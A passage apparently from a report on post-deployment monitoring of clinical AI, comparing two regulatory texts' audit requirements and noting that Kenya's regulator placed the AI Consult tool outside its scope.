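| Report the hospital's results by case type | Not required | Not required, though the provider must describe performance for specific groups where appropriate |
| Set numerical limits for restricting a case type | Not required | Not required, though the hospital must suspend use if it suspects a risk |
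| Restart the count after a version change | Not required | Not required of the hospital |

Neither text therefore requires the blinded review, provisional decisions or numerical limits that most of the audit depends on. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its scope. In their review of Penda's records, Agweyu and colleagues doubt that developers and health services will monitor continuously unless a regulator requires it.
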